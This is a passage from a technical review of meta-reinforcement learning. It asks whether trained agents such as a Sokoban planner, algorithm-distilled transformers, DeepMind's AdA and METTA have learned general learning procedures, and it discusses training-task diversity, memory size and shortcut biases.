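The random vectors had very uneven effects, so some of those averages are rough, but the edits still worked far more often than the random vectors, especially in the third layer. If the stored plan were only a by-product of the agent's decisions, editing it would not change the agent's behaviour in this way. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the predicted plan also switched to the long route, which suggests that the edits did more than repel the agent from certain squares.

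Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out part of the mechanism in a similar Sokoban network. Some parts of its hidden state, which they call path channels, store future moves. The weights that connect these channels represent how each move changes a position, and the network uses them to extend a route square by square. Obstacles produce negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

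These findings come much closer to showing the internal search that defines a mesa-optimiser than the bandit studies do. They don't show that the agent fully meets the definition, because a network can erase blocked routes without scoring its plans against an explicit objective. In addition, Bush and colleagues' evidence that the agent evaluates its plans consists mainly of examples.

### Why a planner may not be a learner

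The Sokoban agent plans in a game whose rules never change. It can see the whole board, and its weights already encode the effect of each move. Standing still for five steps gives it no new information about the level, so any improvement comes from further computation. A bandit agent gains nothing by waiting, because it has to pull an arm to find out what reward the arm gives.

Bush and colleagues found examples of the agent planning in unfamiliar levels, including some with extra boxes and others where walls appeared or disappeared during play. But the agent could see these changes, and boxes still moved as they had in training, so this is evidence of zero-shot generalisation to new levels of a known game.

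A better test of learning would be to swap the controls for left and right without telling the agent, keeping its weights frozen. An agent that could learn the new rule would plan correctly after a few wrong moves. One that could only plan with the old rule would keep making the same mistake, however long it had to think before each move.

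## What kind of training yields a procedure that works on new tasks?

An agent can recover from having its controls swapped after training only if it has learned how to work out what its controls do. One way to teach this is to change the controls so often during training that memorising them doesn't help. The most detailed evidence on how much change this takes comes from image classification, which is not reinforcement learning because the networks take no actions and earn no rewards. Kirsch and colleagues trained networks on sequences of labelled pictures and showed them the correct label after every guess. An agent has a harder problem, because what it finds out depends on what it does.

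### Thousands of tasks from one set of pictures

The researchers started with MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and turned it into as many tasks as they wanted. For each task they mixed up the pixels, so that every value in the new picture was a random weighted sum of all the values in the old one. Then they shuffled the labels, so that every 3 might count as a 7. If $x_i$ is a picture and $y_i$ its label, task $k$ consists of the pairs

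$$\left(A^{(k)} x_i,\ \rho^{(k)}(y_i)\right),$$

where the matrix $A^{(k)}$ does the mixing and $\rho^{(k)}$ the shuffling. A mixed picture looks like noise to a person, but two pictures that were similar before usually stay similar, so there is still something to learn. The labels alone allow 3,628,800 arrangements.

Training lowers the average error over the whole sequence,

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \ell\left(f_\theta(D_{1:j-1},\, x_j),\ y_j\right)\right],$$

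where $D_{1:j-1}$ holds the pictures and labels so far and $\ell$ measures how wrong the next guess is. If a task's labels are freshly shuffled, no network can expect to get more than one first guess in ten right. Any improvement after that has to come from the examples.

### From storing tasks to learning them

Kirsch and colleagues trained separate transformers on different numbers of tasks, from one to about 17 million, then froze the weights and measured how much each transformer improved over a sequence of pictures. Those trained on few tasks memorised them all, so they did well on those tasks from the first picture and didn't improve. Those trained on more tasks improved over the sequence, but only on tasks they had trained on, which is task identification. Those trained on about 8,192 or more tasks also improved on new tasks, including some built from Fashion-MNIST, a collection of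 clothing pictures.

A second experiment suggests why the change happens. An ordinary classifier that saw one picture at a time had to store each task, so the number it could handle grew only in proportion to its size. A transformer that saw a sequence had the same limit until it was large enough and had enough training tasks, after which it could handle a seemingly unlimited number. This fits Abram Demski's guess that, at some level of complexity, it is easier to learn a general way of adapting than to learn every special case. The threshold of 8,192 comes from these pictures and these networks, and there is no reason to expect the same one for robots or games.

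The next table shows how well networks trained only on altered MNIST digits could label a picture after seeing 99 examples. The LSTM is a common kind of recurrent network. Gradient descent, the ordinary method of learning by changing weights, makes one update per example here. VSML, an earlier system of Kirsch's, uses many small recurrent networks that share the same weights, which is meant to make its learning procedure more general.

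| Test pictures | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent | VSML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% | 68.5% |
| KMNIST Japanese characters | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% | 54.7% |
| CIFAR10 photographs | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% | 24.1% |

The transformer trained on digits learned clothing as well as one trained on clothing, but a network trained on clothing learned digits less well than one trained on digits. No method did well on photographs, where guessing would give 10% accuracy. Accuracy rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues passed the photographs first through a network already trained to recognise everyday images, so the learned procedure could use prior knowledge about pictures.

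### Why memory sets the limit

The LSTM had barely learned to learn even on the digits it had trained on, where it scored only 25%, so its 28% on clothing does not show a failure to transfer.

Kirsch and colleagues suspected that the recurrent network had too little memory, because its hidden state has a fixed size while a transformer's context grows. They varied the memory size of several kinds of network and found that it predicted performance much better than the number of weights did. Networks with equally large memories performed about equally well, even when their numbers of weights differed widely.

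The bandits that Duan and colleagues used need little memory, because a few counts summarise the past. A picture task needs far more, since even a learner that kept only the average picture for each label would have to store 7,840 numbers, 784 for each of the ten labels.

With uniformly shuffled labels, the error hardly changed for about 35,000 training steps and then dropped sharply. This plateau was longer with more tasks and shorter with larger batches. It disappeared when Kirsch and colleagues gave part of every batch the same fixed arrangement of labels. The network memorised that arrangement first and then learned the general procedure, even when the mix was heavily skewed. The researchers think language may contain many such easy starting points. DeepMind's AdA agent also depends on a curriculum, though of a different kind.

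### Imitating another agent's progress

An agent that learns from rewards has no correct labels, but researchers can supply some by recording another agent and training a network to predict what it did. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, recorded whole learning histories. They trained a separate agent on each of many tasks with an ordinary algorithm and saved everything it did, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. Then they trained one transformer on all the histories by minimising

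$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{n}\sum_{t} \log P_\theta\left(a_t^{(n)} \mid h_{t-1}^{(n)},\, o_t^{(n)}\right),$$

where $a_t^{(n)}$ is the action that agent $n$ took at step $t$, $o_t^{(n)}$ is what it observed, and $h_{t-1}^{(n)}$ is the history before that step, with rewards included. Because the recorded agent keeps getting better, its next action tends to be slightly better than those in the history. A network that predicts it well has to predict the improvement too. On a new task, the network starts with an empty context, acts, and fills the context with its own results.

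One test environment was Dark Room, a nine-by-nine grid with an invisible goal. The agent starts each attempt in the centre and has 20 steps. It knows its own position but can find the goal only by noticing a reward. In a harder task, it had to find an invisible key and then an invisible door, and training covered fewer than 2,000 of the 6,561 possible combinations of positions. The transformer improved over successive attempts in both tasks and ended up level with an RL² agent that had trained for a billion steps. In a three-dimensional water maze seen through a camera, it came within 13% of RL². The transformer needed a context of two to four attempts to reach near-optimal play. A copy trained only on experts' records mostly failed to improve, presumably because those records contain no searching or recovery from mistakes.

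The transformer also learned in fewer steps than the algorithm it imitated, partly because the original ran many copies of an agent at once and pooled their experience, while each recorded history followed one copy. Laskin and colleagues found that training on only every tenth attempt also sped up learning, by giving the network examples with bigger jumps in skill.

The paper's most informative test of generalisation used bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls. The odd-numbered arms gave higher rewards in 95% of the training tasks, and the even-numbered arms did in 95% of the test tasks. RL² did well on tasks like those in training but failed on the reversed ones. The transformer, which was trained to imitate UCB, did nearly as well as UCB on the reversed tasks.

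The two training methods probably explain this difference. RL² trains for reward, and an agent that favours odd arms gets more reward in training. UCB's choices don't depend on how the arms are numbered, so favouring odd arms does little to help a network predict them. A Bayes-optimal agent would also have tried odd arms first, but it would have switched to the even ones if the odd ones gave low rewards, because this happened in one training task in 20. RL² had not learned to do this. The transformer's generality came from UCB, an algorithm that people had designed.

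### Would a simple trick do as well?

A LessWrong post, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's in-context RL paper*, disputes the claim that the transformer had learned a reinforcement-learning algorithm. The tasks in Dark Room differ only in where the goal is, so an agent could do well with one rule: return to where an earlier attempt in the context ended with a reward, or wander if none did. One success is enough for nearly perfect play, because an agent that remembers the goal can reach it from the centre of the room in four or five steps on average, which leaves about 15 steps for collecting rewards.

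The same rule explains why the network trained on experts failed. Experts always reach the goal, so their records contain no examples of what to do when no reward comes. The post suggests that such a network picks a familiar goal and keeps walking to it. It also suggests that the distilled agent's apparent exploration is an imitation of a beginner's aimless movement.

This objection is strong for Dark Room, where the rule alone could explain the results. It is weaker for the reversed bandits, because returning to the last arm that gave a reward is a poor strategy when every arm sometimes gives a reward, and the transformer nearly matched UCB. But the number of arms and the kind of reward were still the same as in training.

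According to the post, strong evidence would be an agent that trained on Dark Room and then learned a quite different task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. The key-and-door experiment doesn't count, because Laskin and colleagues trained on that task too. In the comments, the author also doubted that the approach would scale, because an agent forgets whatever drops out of its context, and a few attempts in a large environment with random events don't contain enough information.

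### From a four-legged robot to a pole on a cart

Kirsch's doctoral thesis, *Automating AI Research* (2025), describes an experiment closer to what was requested in the post. He combined imitation of learning histories with the random mixing from the picture experiments. The histories came from PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and the network had to predict the actions of later, better versions of the agent from the experience of earlier ones. In a small grid world, the network learned faster when the gap between the two versions was wider.

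Without mixing, the trained networks worked on only a narrow range of tasks. A network trained to make a simulated four-legged robot, Ant, walk either forwards or backwards learned to walk in whichever direction was rewarded, though it sometimes mistook one task for the other and did not correct itself. A network trained on only one direction did not learn the other. Alver and Precup cite the same kind of failure in RL². Kirsch did not expect networks trained on so few tasks to be able to control a different robot.

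He then mixed the robot's sensor readings into 64 numbers and its motor commands into 16, with new random weights for every task. This scrambles the controls much more thoroughly than swapping left and right, and it gives every machine the same number of inputs and outputs. A network trained only on scrambled versions of Ant, and whose weights were frozen after training, improved with practice on three other machines: a jointed arm that reaches for a target, a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, and a cart that balances a pole.

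A stored way of walking on four legs cannot help with a pole, so this is better evidence of a general procedure than anything from Dark Room. But the procedure was weak. It tended to learn faster than PPO at the start, but then levelled off at a much lower score. On HalfCheetah its score rose but stayed below zero, and the robot could have scored about zero by standing still. Some of the improvement might come from a crude rule, such as making smaller movements when the rewards are bad. Kirsch expects larger models, longer contexts and a wider range of training tasks to help.

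### Predicting the best action

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which also learns from recorded data but doesn't need histories of an agent improving. Each training example contains a sample of experience from one task, a state from the same task, and the best action in that state. The network learns to predict the best action from the experience and the state. The experience can come from an agent of any quality, but the method requires knowing the best actions for every training task.

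As *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) explains, such a network in effect carries out posterior sampling, the method that Zintgraf and colleagues compared with Bayes-optimal search on their grid. From the experience $D$ in its context, it implicitly forms a probability for each task $\tau$, draws one task and acts as if that were the true one. This follows from the training objective. The lowest possible prediction error comes from matching the true frequencies, so a perfectly trained network gives action $a$ in state $s$ the probability

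$$P(a \mid s, D) = \sum_{\tau} P(\tau \mid D)\ \mathbf{1}\left[a = \pi^{\star}_{\tau}(s)\right],$$

where $\pi^{\star}_{\tau}$ is the best policy for task $\tau$ and the bracketed term is 1 if that policy would choose $a$ and 0 otherwise. If the experience so far leaves a 70% chance that the left door is the right one, the network goes left 70% of the time. As evidence accumulates, the probabilities concentrate on the true task and performance improves.

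The formula is essentially the one Conjecture used to argue that meta-trained agents might plan, and it has the same weakness. A perfectly trained Decision-Pretrained Transformer would never pull the informative arm in Wang and colleagues' bandit. It explores only because it is uncertain which task it faces, and never gives up reward purely to gain information.

*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* reports that its method explored in new tasks, including some outside the training distribution. The paper also includes a proof that the method can learn faster than the algorithms that produced its training data.

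### How far does this scale?

In *Vintix II*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2026) trained a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with 928 million weights on 209 tasks from ten domains, including robot arms, two-handed manipulation, driving, and the heating and cooling of buildings. They collected data by adding different amounts of noise to the actions of skilled agents, and labelled each state with the action the skilled agent would have taken. They held out 46 tasks for testing, all from the same ten domains.

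Scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for the skilled agent. With 2,500 steps of skilled play on a held-out task in its context, the model scored 102 in driving, 100 and 78 in two sets of control and energy tasks, and 92 in the building tasks. These strong results measure imitation, because the context already contained an example of the task done well.

The model's results with an empty context therefore matter more. In eight of the ten domains, it did about as well as with the demonstrations. It may have learned by trial and error what the demonstrations would have shown, or the held-out tasks may have been so similar to the training tasks that there was little to learn. In several domains, the model was close to the skilled agent on its first attempt at the training tasks, which shows how much was already stored in its weights. For held-out tasks, the main comparison gives only one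 score per domain, so it cannot separate learning from zero-shot generalisation.

The results on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks are clearer. When only the goal position was new, the model scored 85 without any demonstrations, slightly more than a rival system that had 100. On five entirely new tasks, it did noticeably worse without demonstrations than with them, as it did in two-handed manipulation. A general procedure should allow an agent to learn a new task by practice, though some researchers consider the five new Meta-World tasks unrealistic without extra information. Polubarov and colleagues themselves conclude that the model's ability to explore is still limited.

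The researchers also checked whether the model's behaviour looked like posterior sampling. They fixed a state, lengthened the context from nothing to 500 steps of skilled play, and drew 100 actions at each length. The actions varied widely when the context was short and less as it grew. Posterior sampling predicts this, but almost any model that uses its context would also become more certain.

These experiments don't test the model on an eleventh domain, because it has separate input and output layers for each group of tasks with the same sensors and controls. Connecting it to an unfamiliar machine would require training new layers. Kirsch's random mixing avoids this problem by giving every machine the same interface, but nobody has shown that it reaches comparable scores.

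### Learning the rule that changes the weights

Another approach keeps the distinction between an agent and its learning algorithm, and trains the algorithm. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a researcher writes down a loss, a formula that scores the agent's behaviour, and the agent's weights $\theta$ move in the direction that lowers it. Kirsch's MetaGenRL replaces the formula with a second neural network, whose weights are $\phi$:

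$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \alpha\, \nabla_\theta L_\phi(\theta;\ \text{experience}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of each step. The outer loop adjusts $\phi$ so that agents trained with this loss earn more reward. Afterwards $\phi$ stays frozen, but every new agent still changes its own $\theta$ as it practises. The thesis reports that such learned rules carry over well, in some cases from toy problems to simulated robots and Atari games. They have some of this generality built in, since people designed the gradient step that the rule feeds into.

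*Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) took the idea much further. Its learning rule is a network that takes an agent's actions, rewards and predictions as input and produces targets for the agent to move towards. The researchers trained the rule on the experience of many agents playing 57 Atari games. Agents that used it then beat established algorithms on Procgen, although its training had included no Procgen games.

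No frozen agent in this section transferred this far with comparable scores, but only the learned rule transfers here. The new agent starts with untrained weights and needs a great deal of practice, whereas the distilled transformers adapt within a few to a few hundred attempts. The new agent also stores what it learns in its weights, so it doesn't lose this when earlier experience drops out of a context.

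In principle the two approaches are equally powerful. Kirsch sketches a proof that a large enough recurrent network with frozen weights can simulate a network that rewrites its own weights, by storing those weights in its memory. The sketch doesn't show that training would find such a simulation. The memory would also have to be at least as large as the simulated network, so the limit from the picture experiments applies here too.

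### When one action is right too often

All these methods need varied training tasks, but variety isn't enough if one answer is usually right. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) analyse a minimal example in *Connect the Dots*, a paper mainly about training language-model agents. An agent sees the rewards for two actions before choosing one. In the first situation, action 1 gives a reward of 0.6 and action 2 gives 0.4. In the second, the rewards are swapped. The first situation occurs with probability $q$.

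The agent only has to read the two numbers and take the larger, which earns 0.6 every time. Suppose that $q = 0.8$. Always taking action 1 earns

$$0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.56,$$

compared with 0.5 for choosing at random. More than half of the possible gain is available to an agent that ignores what it sees. If the mix is later reversed, that agent earns 0.44.

Chen and colleagues gave the agent a policy with four adjustable numbers,

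$$\pi(\text{action } 1 \mid z_1, z_2) = \sigma(w_1 z_1 - w_2 z_2 + b_1 - b_2),$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the visible payouts and $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The weights $w$ let the choice depend on the payouts. The biases $b$ favour one action whatever the payouts are. The agent trains by the basic policy-gradient rule, starting from zero.

With an even mix, the biases stay at zero and the agent learns to choose correctly in both situations, but the log-odds of the correct action rise at a rate of only 0.001. Under the equations with $q = 0.8$, the log-odds of action 1 initially rise at 0.076 in the common situation and 0.074 in the rare one, where action 1 is wrong. Learning to favour an action is about 75 times faster than learning to tell the two situations apart because they look so alike.

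If the weights can grow without limit, the agent eventually chooses correctly even in the rare situation, though a bias towards action 1 remains. But this can take a very long time. In a simulation with $q = 0.8$, the agent still preferred action 1 in both situations after 800,000 updates.

Chen and colleagues then added weight decay, a common penalty that keeps weights small, as a stand-in for the limited capacity of a real network. They computed the end point of training for 11 mixes. The imbalance hardly mattered at 60 to 40. At 70 to 30 or more uneven mixes, the agent settled on a policy that strongly favoured the same action in both situations, and its reward depended heavily on which mix it met after training.

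This example, with four parameters and a single choice, is much simpler than a large network with a memory, so the 70-to-30 boundary has no general meaning. The mechanism is plausible elsewhere, though, since RL² behaved similarly when it was trained on bandits whose odd-numbered arms usually gave higher rewards.

The result seems to clash with the picture experiments, where a skewed mix of labels made training easier and the network still learned the general procedure. The difference may lie in how the two kinds of training correct a confident mistake. If a network gives the correct answer a probability of $p$, the push towards that answer in classification is proportional to $1 - p$, so it is strongest when the network is most wrong. In the policy gradient, the push is proportional to $p(1-p)$, because an agent rarely tries an action to which it gives a low probability. At $p = 0.01$, this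 is 100 times weaker than in classification. A classifier can therefore learn a shortcut first and abandon it later, while an agent trained on rewards may rarely try the actions that would show its shortcut is wrong.

Shuffling removes the shortcut in both cases. Kirsch and colleagues shuffled the labels. In one of the training games that Chen and colleagues built, every new environment randomly reassigns the four movement buttons, so no button is right more often than the others.

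## How far does adaptation reach in simulated worlds and robots?

A robot that moves from simulation to the real world faces a milder version of the shuffled-buttons problem, because real joints and objects never respond to commands exactly as simulated ones do. OpenAI's robot hand, Gwern Branwen's example of a fast, specialised learner, had to cope with these differences, but its task stayed the same. DeepMind's AdA has to adapt to worlds whose rules change. The robot-arm benchmark Meta-World requires even more adaptation, since it tests agents on skills they have never practised.

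### A hand trained on ever wider physics

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network in simulation to control a five-fingered hand, then used it to solve a real cube. A standard program works out the sequence of moves, and the network only carries them out, either by turning the top face or by flipping the cube to bring another face to the top. About 12 times a second, the network receives the target and noisy estimates of where the fingertips and cube are, and chooses movements for 20 joints.

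The network's inputs don't include the cube's weight, how slippery it is, or the reward. They do show how far the cube is from the target, and the training reward depends largely on that distance. Because the network is an LSTM, it can store information about how the cube responded to earlier movements and use it to adjust later ones.

In domain randomisation, people normally choose how widely each property of the simulation varies. Akkaya and colleagues automated this choice. For each property $i$, such as friction or gravity, a program draws a value uniformly between a lower limit $\phi_i^L$ and an upper limit $\phi_i^H$. Both limits start at the same value, based on measurements of the real robot, so training begins in a single environment. The program then widens the ranges by repeating three steps.

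1. It picks one property, sets it to one of its two limits, and draws all the others from their current ranges.
2. It runs the policy there and counts how many targets the hand reaches.
3. Once it has enough runs for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above an upper threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the limit inwards.

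The researchers summarise the width of the $d$ ranges by a number they call entropy,

$$\mathcal{H} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \log\left(\phi_i^H - \phi_i^L\right).$$

If the entropy rises by 1, the ranges have become about 2.7 times as wide on average.

To measure the effect on a real robot, they used an easier task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A run ends after 50 successes, or earlier if the hand drops the block or takes too long. They ran each policy 500 times in simulation and 10 times on the robot.

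| Training ranges | Entropy | Average successes in simulation | Average successes on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by hand | at most −0.348 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the policy trained on the hand-chosen ranges and the one trained on the large automatic ranges, because both had the same training time and settings. They scored almost equally well in simulation, but on the robot the second achieved about five times as many successes. The simulation test used the hand-chosen ranges, which the first policy had trained on, so its high score there was weak evidence of how well it would do on the robot.

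The average range was about 3.6 times as wide in the widest automatic setting as in the smallest. The policies with wider ranges also trained for longer, and the last two used more computing power, so the improvement can't be attributed to range width alone. The robot averages are also rough, because each comes from only ten runs.

Transfer from simulation to a physical robot can be fragile. An older OpenAI policy averaged 18.8 successes in the original work but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it, presumably because both the robot and the simulation had changed since then.

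The hand could transfer well without adapting, because training on wide ranges of physics could also teach it a cautious grip that works on slippery and rough blocks alike and needs no memory. Changing the physics or wiping the memory mid-run helps to tell the two apart. An agent that adapts should do worse for a while and then recover, whereas a fixed grip would not improve with time. Akkaya and colleagues report clear signs in their policy's LSTM hidden state that it learns during use.

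They had expected this. They hypothesised that a network of limited capacity cannot store a separate solution for every environment once the environments are varied enough, so it has to learn to adjust. Kirsch and colleagues later found such a change from storing solutions to adjusting in their picture experiments as the number of training tasks grew. The hand's network, though, only has to work out how one hand and one object move. Training also took a great deal of computation. The cube policy gathered about 13,000 years of simulated experience over several months, on 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines.

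Widening the ranges gradually also mattered. New policies trained on wide ranges from the start learned more slowly, and the wider the ranges, the slower they learned. Akkaya and colleagues suspect that with a hard enough task and wide enough ranges, a new policy would succeed too rarely to learn anything.

### A world with hidden rules

In 2021 DeepMind introduced XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world with generated landscapes, objects and goals. DeepMind trained agents there to do well on their first attempt at a new game. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a second version of XLand, built to test adaptation, and AdA, the agent DeepMind trained in it. Hoppmann and Scholz trace landmark methods in meta-reinforcement learning, culminating in AdA.

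The second version adds production rules, which work a little like chemical reactions. Each rule has a condition and a list of new objects. When a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, for example, both may vanish and a purple cube may appear in their place. The list can also be empty, in which case the two objects simply disappear. One game can have several rules, and the designers can hide them in three ways:

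- They can hide a whole rule, so that the agent knows only that it exists.
- They can hide one object wherever it occurs in the rules.
- They can name the objects but hide what has to happen to them.

Altogether there are more than $10^{40}$ possible tasks.

AdA sees the world through a camera at its own position and receives a coded description of its goal, a condition such as two objects being close together. It earns reward whenever the condition holds. The agent is therefore told what to achieve and has to find out only how to achieve it in that world. In Biedenkapp's hidden setting and in Dark Room, by contrast, the agent can discover what earns a reward only by receiving one.

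An attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds, during which the agent makes 75 to 300 decisions. In training, each lifetime had one to six attempts. Every attempt at a task starts from the same state, except for the direction the agent faces, so what it has learned about the layout stays useful.

With so many tasks, a random one is usually too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. DeepMind tried two ways to choose better ones. The simpler method tests each new task with the current agent and with a policy that does nothing, and keeps the task only if the two scores meet certain conditions. The other keeps an archive of the tasks with the highest estimated regret, which is the gap between the reward the agent got and the reward it could have got. It measures regret on the last attempt, after the agent has had a chance to adapt. Under both methods, the training tasks gradually became more complex,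 although neither method was designed to do this.

### One task from first attempt to last

In a held-out task called Wrong Pair Disappears, AdA has to discover which objects to combine. A simplified version shows why it needs several attempts. Suppose there are three objects, one pair of them produces the object the agent needs, and either of the other two pairs vanishes. A wrong choice leaves a single object, so nothing more can happen until the next attempt. An agent that forgets everything between attempts succeeds one time in three. An agent that remembers succeeds on its second attempt with probability

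$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2}{3} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{2}{3},$$

and always on its third.

When AdA had only one or two attempts at the real task, it tried different combinations and either found the solution or reached a dead end. With more attempts, it collected the right objects and combined them correctly, then got faster at it. Reaching the goal sooner earns more reward because an attempt always runs for its full time. In a 30-second attempt, an agent that reaches its goal after 20 seconds earns reward for 10 seconds, while one that takes 8 seconds earns reward for 22. By the eighth attempt, AdA scored nearly as well as a copy given extra training on the test tasks, even though it had never had more than six attempts at a task in training.

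AdA's score also rose with more attempts on over 80% of the 1,000 held-out tasks generated for testing, and most of the gain came with the second attempt. With a single attempt, it did as well as an agent trained only on lifetimes of one attempt, so learning to adapt had not made it worse at zero-shot generalisation.

DeepMind also trained a version of AdA for pairs of agents that share a goal. It improved with practice on almost 90% of the two-player test tasks. In some hand-written tasks, the two agents learned over several attempts to divide the work, for instance by passing objects over a wall instead of each carrying them around it. Two copies of AdA did much better than one copy paired with a partner that moved at random.

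### As fast as people?

The claim that AdA adapts on a human timescale is based on 30 tasks that the researchers wrote to cover a wide range of behaviours. Both AdA and the human players improved with practice, and AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the humans' scores, especially over the first few attempts.

The human players complained of lag, which probably lowered their scores. To allow for this, the researchers also divided each group's scores by that group's best result. This makes it easier to compare how quickly the two groups improve, but it removes any difference in how well they finally play, so the comparison supports a claim only about speed. It also doesn't account for earlier learning. AdA had already trained for 100 billion steps in XLand, while the people had a lifetime of experience with objects and tools.

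People failed some tasks that AdA could solve, including one in which all the rules were visible, probably because the controls were awkward. AdA failed a few that people could solve. In one, called Spacer Tool, a player has to use one object to move another. Situations that require this are extremely rare in XLand, so training gave the agent almost no incentive to learn it.

### What the agent needed

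A plain recurrent network of the same total size did not learn to adapt. Giving it access to stored records of its own earlier states closed most of the gap to the full transformer, which did best.

This fits what Kirsch and colleagues found about memory size, and it may explain why an LSTM was enough for the robot hand. The hand's controller needs to track a limited number of physical properties, and each new movement provides more evidence about all of them. An agent in XLand may have to remember that one particular pair of objects vanished two minutes ago, a detail that a short summary of the past can easily lose.

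More memory helped even when the agent already seemed to have enough. Five attempts take at most 1,500 steps, but scores over five attempts kept rising as the researchers extended the transformer's theoretical reach from 1,800 steps to 4,200. The transformer can reach the full distance only indirectly, through the outputs of its lower layers, and the researchers think it uses information more easily when it has direct access.

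Larger networks also did better. As the researchers increased the transformer from 6 million to 265 million weights, scores rose along a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales. The line was steeper when the agent had more attempts, so size helped adaptation more than it helped first attempts. Size also helped more on the tasks that were hardest for AdA. But larger networks take more computing to train, and for a fixed amount of computing the largest was not always the best choice.

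When trained from scratch, a network with 265 million weights did much worse than one with 23 million. It overtook the smaller network only when it spent the first four billion steps partly imitating a small agent that had already been trained. Both methods of selecting tasks did much better than choosing them at random. Increasing the pool from 200 million tasks to 25 billion also improved scores, especially for the larger of two networks tested. The researchers ran most of these comparisons only once per setting because they had seen little variation between runs.

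The length of AdA's training lifetimes limited how long it kept improving. When trained on lifetimes of up to six attempts, it stopped improving after about 13. When trained on lifetimes of up to 24 attempts and given a longer memory, it kept improving for more than 30 minutes of play. A longer memory alone did not help, presumably because the agent had never learned to use it.

AdA could also learn something from a demonstration, although its training had never included any. In one experiment, an expert agent controlled AdA's body during the first attempt, and AdA took over for the rest. AdA couldn't copy the demonstration exactly, but it did better than without one.

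### How new were the worlds?

DeepMind made sure none of the test tasks had appeared in training. But the 1,000 generated tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks, and the hand-written ones used the same kinds of objects, goals and rules. Many of these tests are what Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation, in which familiar parts appear in new combinations.

AdA still does much more than recognise one of a few stored tasks, as Alver and Precup's agents could do with two arms or two ends of a corridor. With so many possible combinations, it has to find out which rules apply and use them. Like the agents that Dasgupta and colleagues trained to investigate systems of five variables, AdA has a procedure for a large family of problems with a fixed form.

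A harder test would be a rule that XLand's language cannot express, such as an object that changes only 10 seconds after two others have touched. An agent that assumes every effect is immediate would attribute the change to whatever it did last. The failure on Spacer Tool suggests that AdA can fail even in a situation the language does allow, if training hardly ever produced it.

### Can a robot arm learn a new skill?

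Meta-World makes it easier to judge how much a test differs from training, because its 50 tasks are recognisable skills such as pressing a button, opening a door or picking up an object. In its ML1 tests, the agent practises one skill and then performs it with a new object or goal position. ML10 trains the agent on ten skills and ML45 on 45, and both test it on five others. The robot arm and its controls stay the same throughout.

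Agents have long struggled with the five held-out skills. Polubarov and colleagues' model did noticeably worse on entirely new Meta-World tasks when it had to explore without demonstrations. Of two agents from 2026 tested on skills of this kind, one succeeded more than half the time and the other failed on all of them.

The successful agent comes from Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*. It has two kinds of memory. Within an attempt, it uses a small network $f$ whose weights $W$ change at every step:

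$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_W\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert f_W(k_t) - v_t \right\rVert^2.$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two different encodings of the latest observation, action and reward, and the small network learns to predict $v_t$ from $k_t$. The outer loop trains the encodings, the step size $\eta_t$ and the starting value of $W$. At the end of each attempt, the agent stores a short summary of it and resets $W$. The agent can look back at these summaries on later attempts.

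METTA combines features of learning in the weights and learning in memory. The main network stays frozen during testing, while other weights change, act as a hidden state and are discarded when the attempt ends. Kirsch's argument that a large enough memory can simulate a network that rewrites its own weights suggests that it matters little which kind of learning we call this.

METTA succeeded more than 50% of the time on the held-out skills in both ML10 and ML45, beating earlier methods by up to about 40 percentage points. All the methods had the same amount of practice in the simulator, and the results are averages over five training runs. But with only five held-out skills, each counts for 20 points of the average, so a score just above 50% could mean moderate success on all five or complete success on two and partial success on a third.

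### What did METTA learn during the test?

The changing weights are the most distinctive part of the method, but they don't explain its success on new skills. Najar and colleagues switched the updates off and found that the ML10 score hardly changed. Their explanation is that the agent is given the goal's location in ML10, so it mainly has to find out which skill the task calls for.

Memory across attempts mattered more. A version without it still succeeded about 30% of the time on the held-out skills, so much of METTA's success on unfamiliar skills does not depend on improvement between attempts. That success may come from the held-out skills' similarity to the training skills. Najar and colleagues mapped the agent's internal representations and found that the held-out tasks lay close to related training tasks. An agent that treats an unfamiliar object like the most similar familiar one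 could do fairly well on its first attempt. The remaining gain requires experience from earlier attempts, but the agent could be using it to choose between movements it can already make.

The updates made a large difference when the agent had more to discover. In an ML1 test where the agent had to push an object to a hidden position, it succeeded much more often on the first attempt with the updates than without them. Without them, it improved over its lifetime but was still behind after 25 attempts. The updates also helped a great deal in a maze task that gave a reward only at the goal. These tests show learning within an attempt more clearly than ML10 does, but they use new starting points and goals rather than new skills.

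### An agent that can infer new goals

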